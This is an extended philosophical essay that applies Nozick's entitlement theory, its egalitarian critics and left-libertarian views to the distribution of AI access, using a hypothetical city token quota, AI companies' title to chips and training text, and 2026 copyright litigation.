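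Egalitarians can reply that they don't require equality at every moment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) describes one such reply, in which Chamberlain's extra money could return to others over time so that people end up equal over their whole lives. The city could do something similar by making unused tokens expire at the end of each month. The developer would then begin every month with 1,000,000 tokens like everyone else.

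Counting every token as profit also overstates the developer's gain. If she spends 9,000 of each 10,000 tokens on running the tutor for the person who gave them, she keeps 400 million, or 400 shares. That is a tenth of what she received, though it still leaves her far ahead.

Rodgers and Rodgers add that the Chamberlain story does not show that any starting point is just, and Nozick assumed an equal start only for the sake of argument. A libertarian would first ask where the city got its tokens. If it had seized the company's data centre, the quotas would be unjust from the beginning, and no later gift could make them just.

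### The effect on third parties

Nozick emphasised that people who stayed away from the games kept their full shares. Cohen replied that they may still have been affected. He argued that one reason to limit people's holdings is to stop anyone from gaining too much power over others.

The neighbour still has 1,000,000 tokens, but what he can do with them depends partly on what other people have. Suppose the city council asks residents for their views on a new rent law. The neighbour uses AI to write one careful letter. The developer uses it to write thousands, each different and well argued, and the council never gets to the neighbour's letter.

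Cohen also doubted that the spectators had agreed to as much as Nozick assumed. Someone may gladly pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play without wanting him to become rich. In an egalitarian society, people who thought about the consequences might refuse to pay. Likewise, the customer agreed to buy tutoring, but nobody asked her whether one person should have 4,001 shares.

Libertarians don't object to people who refuse to trade. Nozick thought socialists should form their own communities, and he noted that about 6% of Israeli adults in the 1970s chose to live in a kibbutz, a collective settlement. But the customer can't prevent the inequality by refusing. If she alone kept her tokens, the developer would still have 4,000.99 shares, and she would have no tutor. She could reasonably buy the tutoring and also vote for a limit on how many tokens anyone may collect.

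A better libertarian reply is that the city should forbid abuses of power and leave holdings alone. It could, for example, ban people from flooding a public consultation under false names. Libertarian theories also include their own limits on property. Gordon Barnes argued that many harmless transfers could together produce extreme inequality and serious harm. Rodgers and Rodgers reply that Nozick seems to have applied his Lockean proviso, the condition that private ownership must not leave others worse off, to transfers as well as to first acquisitions. Mack's version forbids people to use their property in ways that severely nullify others' ability to use their own talents.

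These limits are much weaker than the ones Cohen wanted. Mack could object if the developer bought up nearly all the tokens and left the neighbour no way to earn a living, but not merely because the neighbour had to take a job with her on bad terms. Yet this second sort of outcome worried Cohen, who wrote in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that a history of market transactions can leave most people "forced to work for some or other person or group", with natural rights that they lack the power to use.

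Barnes considers this an empirical question. Rodgers and Rodgers point to economic histories that link private property to growing prosperity in the West. Those histories are evidence that markets give people more opportunities, but they do not rule out some people gaining too much power over others.

In the token story, the developer holds only 0.4% of the city's tokens, so her power over the neighbour is probably slight. Cohen's objection would be much stronger if she held 40%. The objection therefore supports a cap on very large holdings better than it supports equal holdings.

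### What the first shares included

In *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited* (1995), Stanford law professor Barbara Fried questioned the starting point of Nozick's example. Nozick let readers choose any initial distribution, but he assumed that people could transfer their whole share and that recipients could keep all of it. Egalitarians reject this kind of ownership. Suppose the rules had required from the start that anyone who received a large sum pay part of it in tax. The spectators would then never have had the right to give Chamberlain $250,000 free of tax, and collecting the tax would break no promise to him or to them.

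Nozick answered that patterned principles don't give people what his theory does, because they leave out the right to choose what to do with what one has. But people often have things they may not transfer. Citizens may not sell their equal votes, for example, and nobody concludes that the votes aren't theirs. A libertarian can reply that votes are a special case because they are shares of power over other people, while the customer mostly uses tokens for her own business. That distinction is reasonable but needs an argument, and calling the quotas "shares" doesn't settle which rights come with them.

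Fried also argued that owning a thing does not entitle the owner to its "surplus value", the part of its price due to scarcity. Chamberlain could charge so much because hardly anyone else played as well as he did. In her view, he had not earned his talents, and they were "exploitable only because of the society in which he lives". She could say something similar about the developer, who had no serious competitors and used a model that other people had trained.

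Jankovic and Block (2022), in *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, object that if Chamberlain owes society something for using public roads and schools, so do the spectators, who used them too. They add that even if Chamberlain does not deserve all his money, it does not follow that anybody else deserves the rest. If his not deserving it were reason enough to take it, they write, the tax authorities should make him burn the surplus or throw it into a river. *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited* argues that Fried's conclusion does not follow from the parts of Locke's and Nozick's theories that she accepts.

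Jankovic and Block have a good reply to the claim that the developer is in debt to society, but they do not answer the point about the original shares. If the city attached a tax to the quotas when it handed them out, it would not need to show that the developer owed anyone anything, because the taxed part was never hers. They also concede that someone might justify higher taxes on other ethical grounds.

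### Whether property rights have a foundation

A libertarian who treats full ownership as the default needs to show that people have such strong property rights. Thomas Nagel complained in *Libertarianism without Foundations*, his 1975 review of Nozick's book, that Nozick "starts from the unargued premise that individuals have certain inviolable rights". A Mises Institute article traces the dispute to Nagel's denial that people have any property rights independent of society.

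Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of where rights come from, but he did offer an argument for them. People often accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, as when they go to the dentist, and this makes sense because the same person suffers and benefits. But society contains only "different individual people, with their own individual lives", so when a government makes one person suffer to benefit another, the person who suffers is not compensated.

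Rawls used nearly the same argument against utilitarianism. He concluded that society should follow principles everyone would accept under fair conditions, while Nozick concluded that nobody may be sacrificed for others at all. The encyclopedia suggests that Nozick's view may have as much of a foundation as Rawls's.

Even so, this argument falls well short of establishing a right to keep 4 billion tokens. The fact that people lead separate lives is an excellent reason not to take someone's eye for a transplant, but it is much less obvious that taxing the developer's tokens sacrifices her in the same sense.

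In *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, the libertarian writer Mark Friedman tries to close the gap in Nozick's argument. He says every argument needs some premise, and Nozick's is that people are rational agents, so it is wrong to coerce them. Nagel later accepted that each person has a protected sphere of personal and expressive life that majorities must respect. Friedman asks why people's decisions about their own resources should fall outside this sphere.

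Suppose the developer wants to use her tokens to publish an offensive essay. If the city may not forbid the essay, why may it take the tokens? One answer is that a ban controls what she says, whereas a general tax lets her say whatever she likes with the tokens she has left. That answer fails if the tax takes everything. So Friedman has a good argument for some secure property, but not for a right to keep all of it. Nagel takes a similar position in his foreword to a later edition of Nozick's book. He accepts that some rights are inviolable but denies that they include an unlimited right to acquire and dispose of property.

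The quotas are also an awkward example for believers in natural property rights, because the residents did not make their tokens or find them in nature. The city gave them out and could have set conditions. A company that built its own data centre has a stronger claim, provided it acquired the materials justly.

### Taxes that people can foresee

Rawls replied to Nozick that principles of justice should guide the design of institutions, such as tax law and the rules of property, and that nobody has to apply them to each exchange. *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) explains his reasoning. Even if every agreement in a society is fair by Locke's standards, inequalities can build up until later agreements are no longer free and fair. The customer who gives away 10,000 tokens cannot be expected to prevent this, because she does not know what everyone else is doing. Lawmakers can watch the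 overall result and adjust taxes.

Suppose the tax authorities take 70% of Chamberlain's $250,000, leaving him $75,000. If he knew the rate when he signed his contract, he was never entitled to the other $175,000. Rawls wrote that taxes and restrictions "are all in principle foreseeable". The tax also doesn't require anyone to stop people from paying to watch him play.

Libertarians doubt that the taxes would stay foreseeable. Governments that want to do as much as possible for the worst-off must change their policies as technology and needs change, and Rawls agreed that "adjustments in the basic structure are always necessary". If a new program makes tutoring much cheaper, the city may decide that the developer can afford a higher tax. Mack calls foreseeability a false promise, because people can never be sure which holdings will still count as theirs.

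Barnes replied that libertarians can't promise much either, since the developer might lose all her customers next month to a better program. Rodgers and Rodgers answer that the entitlement theory still guarantees that nobody will take away what she already has. This is a real difference, but it matters less if the city announces new rates a year ahead and never applies them to past income. They also say that people in wealthy countries can plan because those countries don't try to preserve exact patterns. But many of these countries tax people to pay for schools and pensions, which suggests that people can also plan well enough under redistributive taxes.

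Thomas Pogge, defending Rawls in *An egalitarian law of peoples* (1994), objected that Nozick treats free-market institutions as the natural starting point and taxes as a later intrusion. Pogge argued that a society has to choose some set of rules, and that neither the rules of a free market nor rules that include taxes are the default. A libertarian who accepts this has to give up the idea, on which Nagel and Nozick disagreed, that property rights exist before any society chooses its rules.

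According to Fried (2011), in *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the right to hold personal property but leaves out freedom of contract and the ownership of businesses. A monthly quota for one's own use looks like personal property, while the developer's 4 billion tokens are closer to business capital, which Rawls left to legislators. The libertarian Loren Lomasky objected that some people's main project in life is building wealth, and that a theory claiming to respect different ways of life should not rank political activity above it.

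### Quotas that people cannot transfer, and transfers that the city taxes

The city could make the quotas non-transferable, so that everybody would receive 1,000,000 tokens a month and nobody could collect more. The customer could still use the tutor if the developer let her run it on her own quota.

But the developer would want something in return. If customers paid her in money, the 400,000 payments would make her rich in money instead of tokens, and the original question would arise again about money. A ban on transfers can keep access to AI equal without making people equal in general. To prevent inequality of money too, the city would have to stop people from paying for tutoring at all, which is the kind of interference Nozick had in mind.

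The ban also disadvantages people who have little use for AI. A gardener who would rather give his tokens to his daughter has to let them expire. The city might still have a good reason for the ban, such as a fear that poor residents would sell their quotas under pressure and then be unable to apply for jobs.

Alternatively, the city could allow transfers and tax them. If it took a quarter of the tokens that the developer receives, it would have 1 billion, enough to give a full quota to 1,000 people who had just moved to the city and had none. The developer would keep 3,001 shares, the customer would have her tutoring, and the city would not have to examine or cancel any gifts.

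Rodgers and Rodgers reply that if the equal quotas and the taxed distribution are both just, then the city's principles do not pick out one correct distribution. Anyone who insisted on equal holdings has therefore given up that view. They are right, but a person who only wanted the newcomers to have enough tokens never insisted on equal holdings.

### Strict equality and a guaranteed minimum

The Chamberlain argument shows that a society cannot both give people full ownership of equal shares and keep those shares equal. Strict egalitarians must restrict what people may do with their shares, keep undoing the results, or settle for equality in something other than current holdings, such as monthly allowances. All three are possible, but the first two burden people, including the 400,000 in the token story who wanted a tutor.

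The argument is much weaker against other principles. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, a very strict egalitarian would have to forbid people from paying to watch Chamberlain, but most patterns would not obviously require such a ban.

In the token story, nobody has fewer than 990,000 tokens after the gifts. If the city had guaranteed everyone a minimum of 500,000, the developer could collect her 4,001 shares without bringing anyone close to that minimum, so the city would have no reason to interfere with the gifts.

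The city would need taxes to help people who fell below the minimum, and Nozick had a separate argument against such taxes. He claimed that redistribution gives some people a partial property right in others, because it lets them decide what purposes part of other people's work will serve. That argument relies on the disputed comparison between taxation and forced labour, and the Chamberlain story does not support it.

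Fried thinks that even a libertarian society could guarantee a basic minimum, because people who do very badly under a set of rules may stop obeying them. This reason is prudential and gives the neighbour no right to the tokens. According to the encyclopedia, Nozick's idea of compensation could also let a state tax people for policing, as long as each of them got enough protection in return. The same reasoning would not easily justify taxing the customer to pay for the neighbour's AI, because the customer would get little or nothing back.

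A minimum still needs a rule about transfers. If the neighbour gave all his tokens to the developer on the first of the month, the city would have to top him up, and he could give the new tokens away on the second. The simplest solution is to make the minimum non-transferable and let people do as they like with anything above it.

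## Whether AI companies justly own what they sell

Anyone who guarantees people a minimum of AI has to get the chips from somebody. Nozick's objection to taking them holds only if the present owner's title was acquired justly at every step. If a thief sold the company its chips, the company has no better title to them than the thief had.

The company bought its chips from a designer, who had paid a factory to make them, and everyone agreed to the price. But a strict libertarian can't treat today's chip prices as the result of free exchange, because governments have subsidised chip factories with tax money and forbidden exports of the best chips to some countries. On this view the state has wronged taxpayers and the buyers whom the export rules shut out. The neighbour is a victim only as a taxpayer, and his loss is probably a few dollars.

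Governments took much of the land in the United States from Native American nations, sometimes in breach of treaties. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. If an AI company built a data centre there, its title would be defective even if it had paid the last owner in full. The company would then owe something to the Sioux, but nothing to a neighbour.

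Electricity often comes from a utility with a legal monopoly. If the utility spreads the cost of a data centre's new power line over everybody's bills, a neighbour pays for part of the line without agreeing to. He could reasonably ask for that money back.

Governments also paid for much of the research behind modern AI, through university grants and military agencies. An egalitarian may conclude that the public has already bought a share of the company's model. A libertarian can reply that scientists published their results for anyone to use, so the company took only what was open to everyone, and that if the taxes were unjust, the government collected them, not the company. The egalitarian has a better case about future research, because a state can attach conditions to its grants, such as free access for schools to any model that results. A company that took the grant would have agreed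 to this condition, but it would not bind anyone else.

The engineers sold their labour for good salaries. A contractor might also pay people in a poor country two dollars an hour to label violent text so that the model learns to avoid it. Nozick thought that a choice among bad options is still voluntary if everyone who narrowed the options acted within their rights. On this view, the low wage alone would not make the company's ownership of the model unjust, but it could be unjust if the contractor had confiscated the workers' passports.

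### Locke's argument from labour

Sales only pass on a title that somebody already has, so each chain of sales must begin with a person who came to own something that nobody owned before. John Locke argued in 1689 that people own their labour, so whoever mixes their labour with an unowned thing comes to own it. On this view, a woman who gathers acorns in a wild forest owns them, as long as there is "enough, and as good" left for others.

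Nozick doubted that people come to own a thing by mixing their labor with it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asked why mixing what he owns with what he doesn't own isn't a way of losing what he owns. If he pours a can of his tomato juice into the sea and it spreads evenly through the water, he has wasted the juice and does not own the sea. He also found it unclear how much a person would come to own by mixing. An astronaut who clears a patch of Mars might claim the patch or the whole planet, and someone who fences a field has worked only on the fence and the ground beneath it.

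Perhaps labouring on something entitles a person to own it because the labour makes it more valuable. Nozick asked why the worker should then own the whole thing rather than just the added value, and he thought nobody had yet devised a workable scheme for owning added value alone. He left the question open, assumed that some principle of acquisition is correct, and spent more effort on the condition that enough be left for others.

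Mancilla's *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* uses the example to question breeders' claims to own genetically modified organisms. It fits AI models at least as well. The company adds its engineers' work to text that millions of other people wrote, and nobody can then separate the two in the model's weights. The company's claim is stronger in one respect, because training turns text into something that can answer questions, whereas the juice did nothing for the sea. But Locke's argument covers only unowned things, and nobody comes to own someone else's table by painting it. If the writers own the text in the relevant sense, the engineers' labour cannot make up for the writers' lack of consent.

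Labour is also becoming a weaker basis for the company's claim, because AI does more of the work. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) states that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months by January.

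The 80% refers only to code, not to the other labour that goes into a model. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that such shares are a poor measure of automation, since nobody knows how to work out from them how much faster engineers have become. People still choose what to build. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the same Anthropic report acknowledged that no AI system had yet designed its own successor without human help.

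Suppose an AI system built each new model, and the engineers only had to start it. Nozick asked whether people who make things without effort, like the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* who trail flowers wherever they walk, have a weaker claim to what they make. If labour deserves property because it is unpleasant, the company's claim would shrink with each new model.

Locke also wrote that the grass his horse had bitten and the turf his servant had cut became his property. By the same reasoning, a company owns what its model writes because it owns the model. If that model helps to write a successor, the company's title to the successor depends on its title to the first model, and hardly at all on anybody's work. If the company had no right to the text it used to build the first model, its title to every successor that model helped to write would also be defective. The comparison with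 the horse would fail if a model were ever a person with rights over itself, because a believer in self-ownership could not let anyone own it.

### The water hole and the new drug

Nozick called his version of Locke's condition the Lockean proviso. Whoever takes an unowned thing ends other people's liberty to use it, but this need not make them worse off. If someone takes a grain of sand from the beach at Coney Island, other people still have plenty of sand to use.

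A strict proviso would forbid anyone to reduce other people's chances of becoming owners. Nozick saw that this might rule out all permanent property once land ran short. Whoever took the last plot left the next person with nothing to claim, so that taking was unjust. But then the previous taker had used up the last permissible claim, so his taking was unjust too, and so on back to the first owner. Nozick therefore required only that people not end up worse off through losing the use of things they could once use freely. An owner who would break this weaker rule may still go ahead if he compensates them.

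Under this rule, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. Someone who fairly owned one water hole among many also may not charge what he likes if all the others dry up, even though he has done nothing wrong. Nozick noted an exception for an owner whose hole survived because he had taken special precautions.

Nozick's other case is a medical researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients may die without it, just as travellers may die without water. But the researcher has not taken anything the patients could otherwise have used, since the chemicals are still easy to get, and the patients are no worse off than if he had never gone into research. Nozick added that someone else could buy the researcher's entire supply without breaking the proviso either.

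The company resembles the researcher. The neighbour had no model before the company trained one, and if the company refuses to serve him, he still has everything he had before.

Advanced chips are scarcer than common chemicals, but people manufacture them, so a company that bought nearly all of them would be holding something more like the drug than the only water hole. Nozick allowed one buyer to take a whole manufactured supply, so chip scarcity helps the neighbour less than one might expect. The proviso applies more directly to the natural resources that a data centre uses. If the company pumped so much groundwater that the neighbour's well ran dry, it would owe him water or compensation, though it wouldn't owe him any AI.

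Rivals who publish their models' weights strengthen the company's position, because people it turns away can use those models instead if they can find a machine to run them. A free tier also leaves its users better off than they would have been without the company. If the company later withdraws it, most of them return to where they started.

Some users may not be able to return to what they did before AI. Suppose the neighbour and all his bookkeeper's other clients let her go when they began using the free tier. She retrained as a nurse, and the tax office closed its telephone line because everyone now asked a chatbot. If the company then ends the free tier, the neighbour has no way to file his taxes and is worse off than before AI existed. Nozick would be reluctant to count this loss, because his proviso excludes harm from ordinary competition, and competition drove the bookkeeper out of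 business. But he also holds that a man's rights over his water hole shrink when his rivals' water holes dry up, even though the man did not cause the drought.

The neighbour has a respectable argument if the service is a necessity and no alternative is left, but a poor one while another company will serve him at a price he can pay. If the argument succeeds, the remedy could be access itself. Nozick thought that the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser. By the same reasoning, the sole supplier of something essential could not turn the neighbour away or charge whatever it liked.

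Nozick believed that a free market would never violate the proviso. He thought people found the possibility interesting only because of the effects of earlier illegitimate state action. A libertarian who objects to chip subsidies and export bans should therefore be slower to assume that the proviso doesn't matter for AI.

Nozick placed a case between the water hole and the drug, in which someone discovers a natural cure in a remote place and takes all of it. At first he deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, and his rights may weaken. Nozick applied the same reasoning to patents, suggesting that they should expire after roughly the time an independent inventor would have needed. AI companies have often matched one another's models within months, so by this test a patent on a training method should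 perhaps last only a short time. Once it expired, other companies could use the method, but the inventor would not have to hand over the weights of its models.

### How people would have fared otherwise

The proviso forbids making people worse off, so applying it requires a baseline for comparison. Nozick admitted that setting this baseline needed more investigation than he could give it. He compared life under private property with life in a world where nobody owns the resources and everyone may use them. That baseline is so low that almost any system of private property would pass the test. *John Locke*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, objects instead that "worse off" is a highly subjective standard and that Locke's own was reasonably objective.

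Cohen objected that Nozick had ignored other ways people might have owned the same resources. Suppose a woman and a man each get 10 units of food a year from open land. She fences all of it, organises the work, and pays him 11 while keeping 30. Nozick's proviso allows this because he now has more than the 10 he got from open land, which is the only alternative Nozick considers. But if the man had fenced the land first and organised the work as well as she did, he would have had the 30. And if they had owned the land jointly, with neither able to use it without the other's agreement, he could have held out for about half of the total of 41.

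The same goes for the copper, water and building land that AI requires. If these had belonged to everybody jointly, the neighbour might have demanded an hour of AI a day before agreeing to the data centre.

Nozick's book contains part of a reply, which is that people who believe in collective ownership also have to explain where it comes from, and why people living near a copper mine should have rights over it that people elsewhere lack. But if everyone on Earth is a joint owner, a single refusal among eight billion could stop the mine from opening. The neighbour's realistic alternative might then be much less than 10.

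Joint ownership is also hard to reconcile with self-ownership, since someone who needs everybody's permission to stand on the ground or eat an apple cannot do much with the body he owns. Cohen accepted this but replied that Nozick never claimed people must be able to do much with their rights over themselves. Cohen points out in *Nozick on Appropriation* that Nozick still considers a worker a self-owner when he is forced to sell his labour every day. If mostly formal rights are enough for the worker, libertarians can't reject joint ownership for leaving people with mostly formal rights.

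This exchange weakens Nozick's baseline more than it supports joint ownership. The neighbour can fairly ask why we should compare against a world in which the first person to build a fence gets everything. But giving everyone a veto is not a plausible alternative either, and anyone who wants a higher baseline has to propose one that people could live under.

### What the authors lost

Unlike copper, training text is produced by people, who are often still alive and able to take legal action over its use. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out press publishers' complaint that AI companies take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the chatbots' summaries may then replace the articles and cost the publishers their income.

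The companies answer that the authors have lost nothing, because a novelist whose book went into the training data still has the book and can still sell it. An industry association supporting OpenAI in court argues that the works "are not copied to be consumed or distributed" but analysed (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

One reply is that the authors lost a fee. In 2025 an American judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material. He held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). This reasoning is sound, but it can't establish that the authors had a right to the fee. People lose a fee only if they were entitled to charge it, and the companies deny that the authors were.

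For libertarians, everything depends on whether an author owns the pattern of words in a book in the way that the customer owns her holiday cabin. Whether the author lost anything should not settle the matter. If a stranger sleeps in the cabin while the customer is away and leaves it spotless, he has trespassed even though she has lost nothing. A novelist whose readers switch to a cheaper novelist has lost sales but has no complaint.

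PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a brief of 23 October in which several publishers also argue that they granted no implied licence by putting their articles online. A newspaper that left its articles open to readers in 2010 plainly agreed to let people read them, but it is much less clear that it agreed to the training of a machine that nobody had yet built.

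### The copyright cases in late 2026

Courts have not settled the question. The largest payment so far came from a case that Anthropic partly won. In 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (ABC News, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books and reports that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them.

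Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same month as Alsup's ruling. The judge thought the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books, but he did not rule out others succeeding with better evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions covered only the uses and the evidence before the court.

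The first American appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite conclusion. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the decision against Ross, which had used thousands of summaries of legal points from the database Westlaw. The court rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write text. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning on chatbots almost immediately.

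*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023. In early November 2026, the newspaper and other publishers, who together claim rights to 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. The US government has taken OpenAI's side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither party. Rijo reports that the foundation considers the training probably fair, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

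Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the European Union's highest court, drew a similar line on 3 November 2026, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He thought an exception for text and data mining generally permits training. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), the exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the text and rights holders have not opted out in a machine-readable form. A chatbot that fetches an article and repeats its wording so closely that nobody needs the original may infringe the publisher's right. That right protects the publisher's investment in the article, so anyone may still use the facts it reports. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

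### What rectification would give, and to whom

Nozick's principle of rectification requires estimating what would have happened without the injustice, so that people can end up closer to that result. The estimate depends heavily on what the injustice was.

If Anthropic's only wrong was to use pirate websites, it should have bought the books, and an author would have earned perhaps two dollars in royalties on one copy. The settlement pays far more, partly because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, which gave the company good reason to settle. If the wrong was training without consent, we can't estimate what authors are owed without knowing the price at which each would have agreed, and some would have refused at any price.

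Others want to pay everyone, arguing that nearly everybody who has written anything online has contributed. The $1.5 billion divided among the world's population comes to about 18 cents each, though companies could owe more in total. But an equal payment would also go to people who never wrote anything, and they have no claim to rectification because nobody took anything from them.

Nozick suggested a rougher method for wrongs that nobody can trace. If the victims of past injustice, or their descendants, are mostly among the worst-off, something close to Rawls's difference principle might be a fair approximation for a time. This method suits old thefts of land and minerals better than it suits books, because the parties to the Anthropic settlement had a list of the books, and published authors are not generally the poorest people in society.

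If the training wronged nobody, rectification requires no payment at all, and the company keeps its model.

None of these outcomes gives the neighbour access to AI. The authors receive money, which they may spend as they like. If a court ordered the company to delete its model, everyone would have less AI. If the court gave the model to the authors instead, it would have several hundred thousand private owners rather than one, and they might charge him more.

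### Libertarians against copyright

Some libertarians think that the authors have no case because copyright is itself unjust. Tom Palmer in 1990, and the patent lawyer Stephan Kinsella at greater length in 2001, argued that people need property rights because they come into conflict over things that only one person can use at a time. Two people cannot grow different crops on the same patch of land, but any number can use the same recipe. Conflict over a recipe arises only when the law lets the first cook forbid others to combine their own flour and eggs in a certain way. On this view, a copyright gives its holder a partial claim on everyone else's paper and computers.

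Rand held nearly the opposite view, that patents and copyrights are the clearest case of property. They protect what a person's mind has produced, and she thought that all production depends on thinking. Nozick was closer to her than to Palmer. He argued that a patent takes nothing from other people that they would have had without the inventor, except from those who would have invented the same thing themselves. This reasoning supports copyright better than patents, since two engineers may independently invent the same valve, but two novelists would not independently write *Middlemarch*.

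Kinsella's best reply is that people still lose the liberty to do as they like with what they own. A defender of copyright can answer that all property restricts what others may do with their belongings, just as, in Nozick's example, a man may not leave his knife in someone else's chest. But copying a novel injures no one in a comparable way. The case for copyright then has to rest on what authors deserve or on the need to encourage them, and libertarians usually distrust both as grounds for property.

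The dispute matters for model weights because they too are information that anyone can copy. A company that quotes Kinsella against novelists cannot complain of theft if its weights leak and strangers copy them. It could sue an employee who leaked them in breach of contract, or object to anyone who broke into its servers, but a contract does not bind people who never signed it. For the same reason, the company's terms could forbid customers to train rival models on its answers, but would not stop a third party from using answers posted online.

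Even if Kinsella is entirely right, the neighbour gains only a liberty, in Hohfeld's sense. He could copy the weights without wronging anyone if he came across them, but the company could still keep them secret, and his laptop still could not run them. For defenders of intellectual property, the difficulty is that the stronger the company's right to its weights, the harder it is to see why authors should have no comparable right to the text the company used to make them.

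### Equal claims on natural resources

Left-libertarians think that natural resources belong in some sense to everyone, but they do not give each person a veto over their use, as joint ownership would. In their view, anyone may take resources without asking, provided that they leave or pay others a fair share.

Left-libertarians disagree about how much each person may claim. Hillel Steiner would have owners pay the full value of their natural resources into a global fund, to which everyone has an equal claim. Peter Vallentyne would have them pay a competitive rent, to be spent on equalising people's opportunities for a good life. Michael Otsuka would let people acquire resources only if they leave others enough for an equal opportunity for well-being, so someone with a serious disability may claim more than an equal share. If the neighbour were blind, an AI account might be covered under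 Otsuka's principle but not under Steiner's.

The more of the company's wealth comes from nature, the more of it these claims cover. A chip is made of sand, copper and small amounts of rarer metals. If it sells for $30,000 and the ore in the ground was worth $30, a thousandth of the price belongs to everyone. Energy draws more on nature, because it uses the gas field, the river behind the dam and the atmosphere that absorbs the fumes. The land also counts, at the value it would have with no building on it.

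Text seems to be entirely a human product, so most left-libertarians would say it belongs to its writers. Steiner's theory would give everyone a claim to some of it, because he denied that the dead can pass on property. In his theory, whatever they leave becomes unowned, and everyone has an equal claim to its value. This rule would cover most of what people wrote before 1900 and much of the copyrighted text. But copying an old novel doesn't use it up, so if everyone had the right to train on it, that right would cost nothing in a competitive market. The fund would collect money only where a publisher wanted to stop others from using a text.

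The main objection is that people create most of AI's value rather than finding it in nature. Locke himself thought that labour accounts for nine-tenths of the value of useful products, and in most cases for ninety-nine hundredths. Nozick proposed settling how much such theories matter by measuring the share of all income that comes from untransformed land and raw materials. Suppose an AI industry earned $100 billion a year and natural resources accounted for 5% of that. Dividing the $5 billion among eight billion people would give each person about 60 cents a year.

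Left-libertarians have two replies. Steiner's, the more radical, is that some of what people seem to have made comes partly from natural resources. He counted human genetic information as a natural resource, so some of the value of a gifted engineer's work would come from something nobody made. Few libertarians will accept this, because it is hard to reconcile taxing the value of people's genes, even by taxing their parents as Steiner proposed, with the claim that each person fully owns herself.

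The more modest reply is that the fund would not depend on AI companies alone. It would also collect rent on oil fields, farmland and the centres of large cities, where land is worth far more than the ground under a data centre. An equal share of that rent might well pay for the neighbour's account, with most of the money coming from landlords and oil companies.

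## Egalitarian principles and the share of AI each would give

Left-libertarians think everyone is entitled to an equal share of what nobody made. Egalitarians also care how a society divides what people make, including AI, but they disagree about which division is fair. Their disagreements are easiest to follow when they all choose from the same table of options.

Suppose the neighbour, a nurse, a shopkeeper and the customer live in one country. Their government could adopt any of four sets of rules for tax and property. The table shows how many units of AI service each person would have under each set, where a unit is an hour of a capable model's work each week.

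| Rules | Neighbour | Nurse | Shopkeeper | Customer | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 100 | 17.6 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 13.9 |
| C | 10 | 14 | 24 | 40 | 88 | 18.1 |
| D | 14 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 17.2 |

If people invest less in AI when they keep less of what they earn from it, redistribution shrinks the total. Equal shares would then reduce it the most, to 48 units out of a possible 100.

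Someone who wants the largest total chooses A, and a strict egalitarian chooses B. Someone who wants everybody to have at least 10 units rejects A, and chooses C if she wants the largest total among the remaining options. C also has the largest sum of the square roots of the shares, a measure that counts an extra unit for less the more a person already has. Someone who wants the smallest share to be as large as possible chooses D.

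A follower of Nozick's entitlement theory cannot choose, because the table doesn't show how people acquired their units. The customer in A might have stolen her 60 units or built the servers herself.

### Rawls and the smallest share

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asked which principles people would agree to in an imaginary "original position". They choose from behind a veil of ignorance, so nobody knows whether she will be rich or poor, talented or not. Rawls describes them as mutually disinterested, meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests, though they need not be selfish in ordinary life. Because of the veil, nobody can hold out for rules that suit her own position.

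Rawls thought that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would first secure equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. They would then allow social and economic inequalities on two conditions. The better positions must be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must benefit the worst-off as much as possible, which Rawls called the difference principle.

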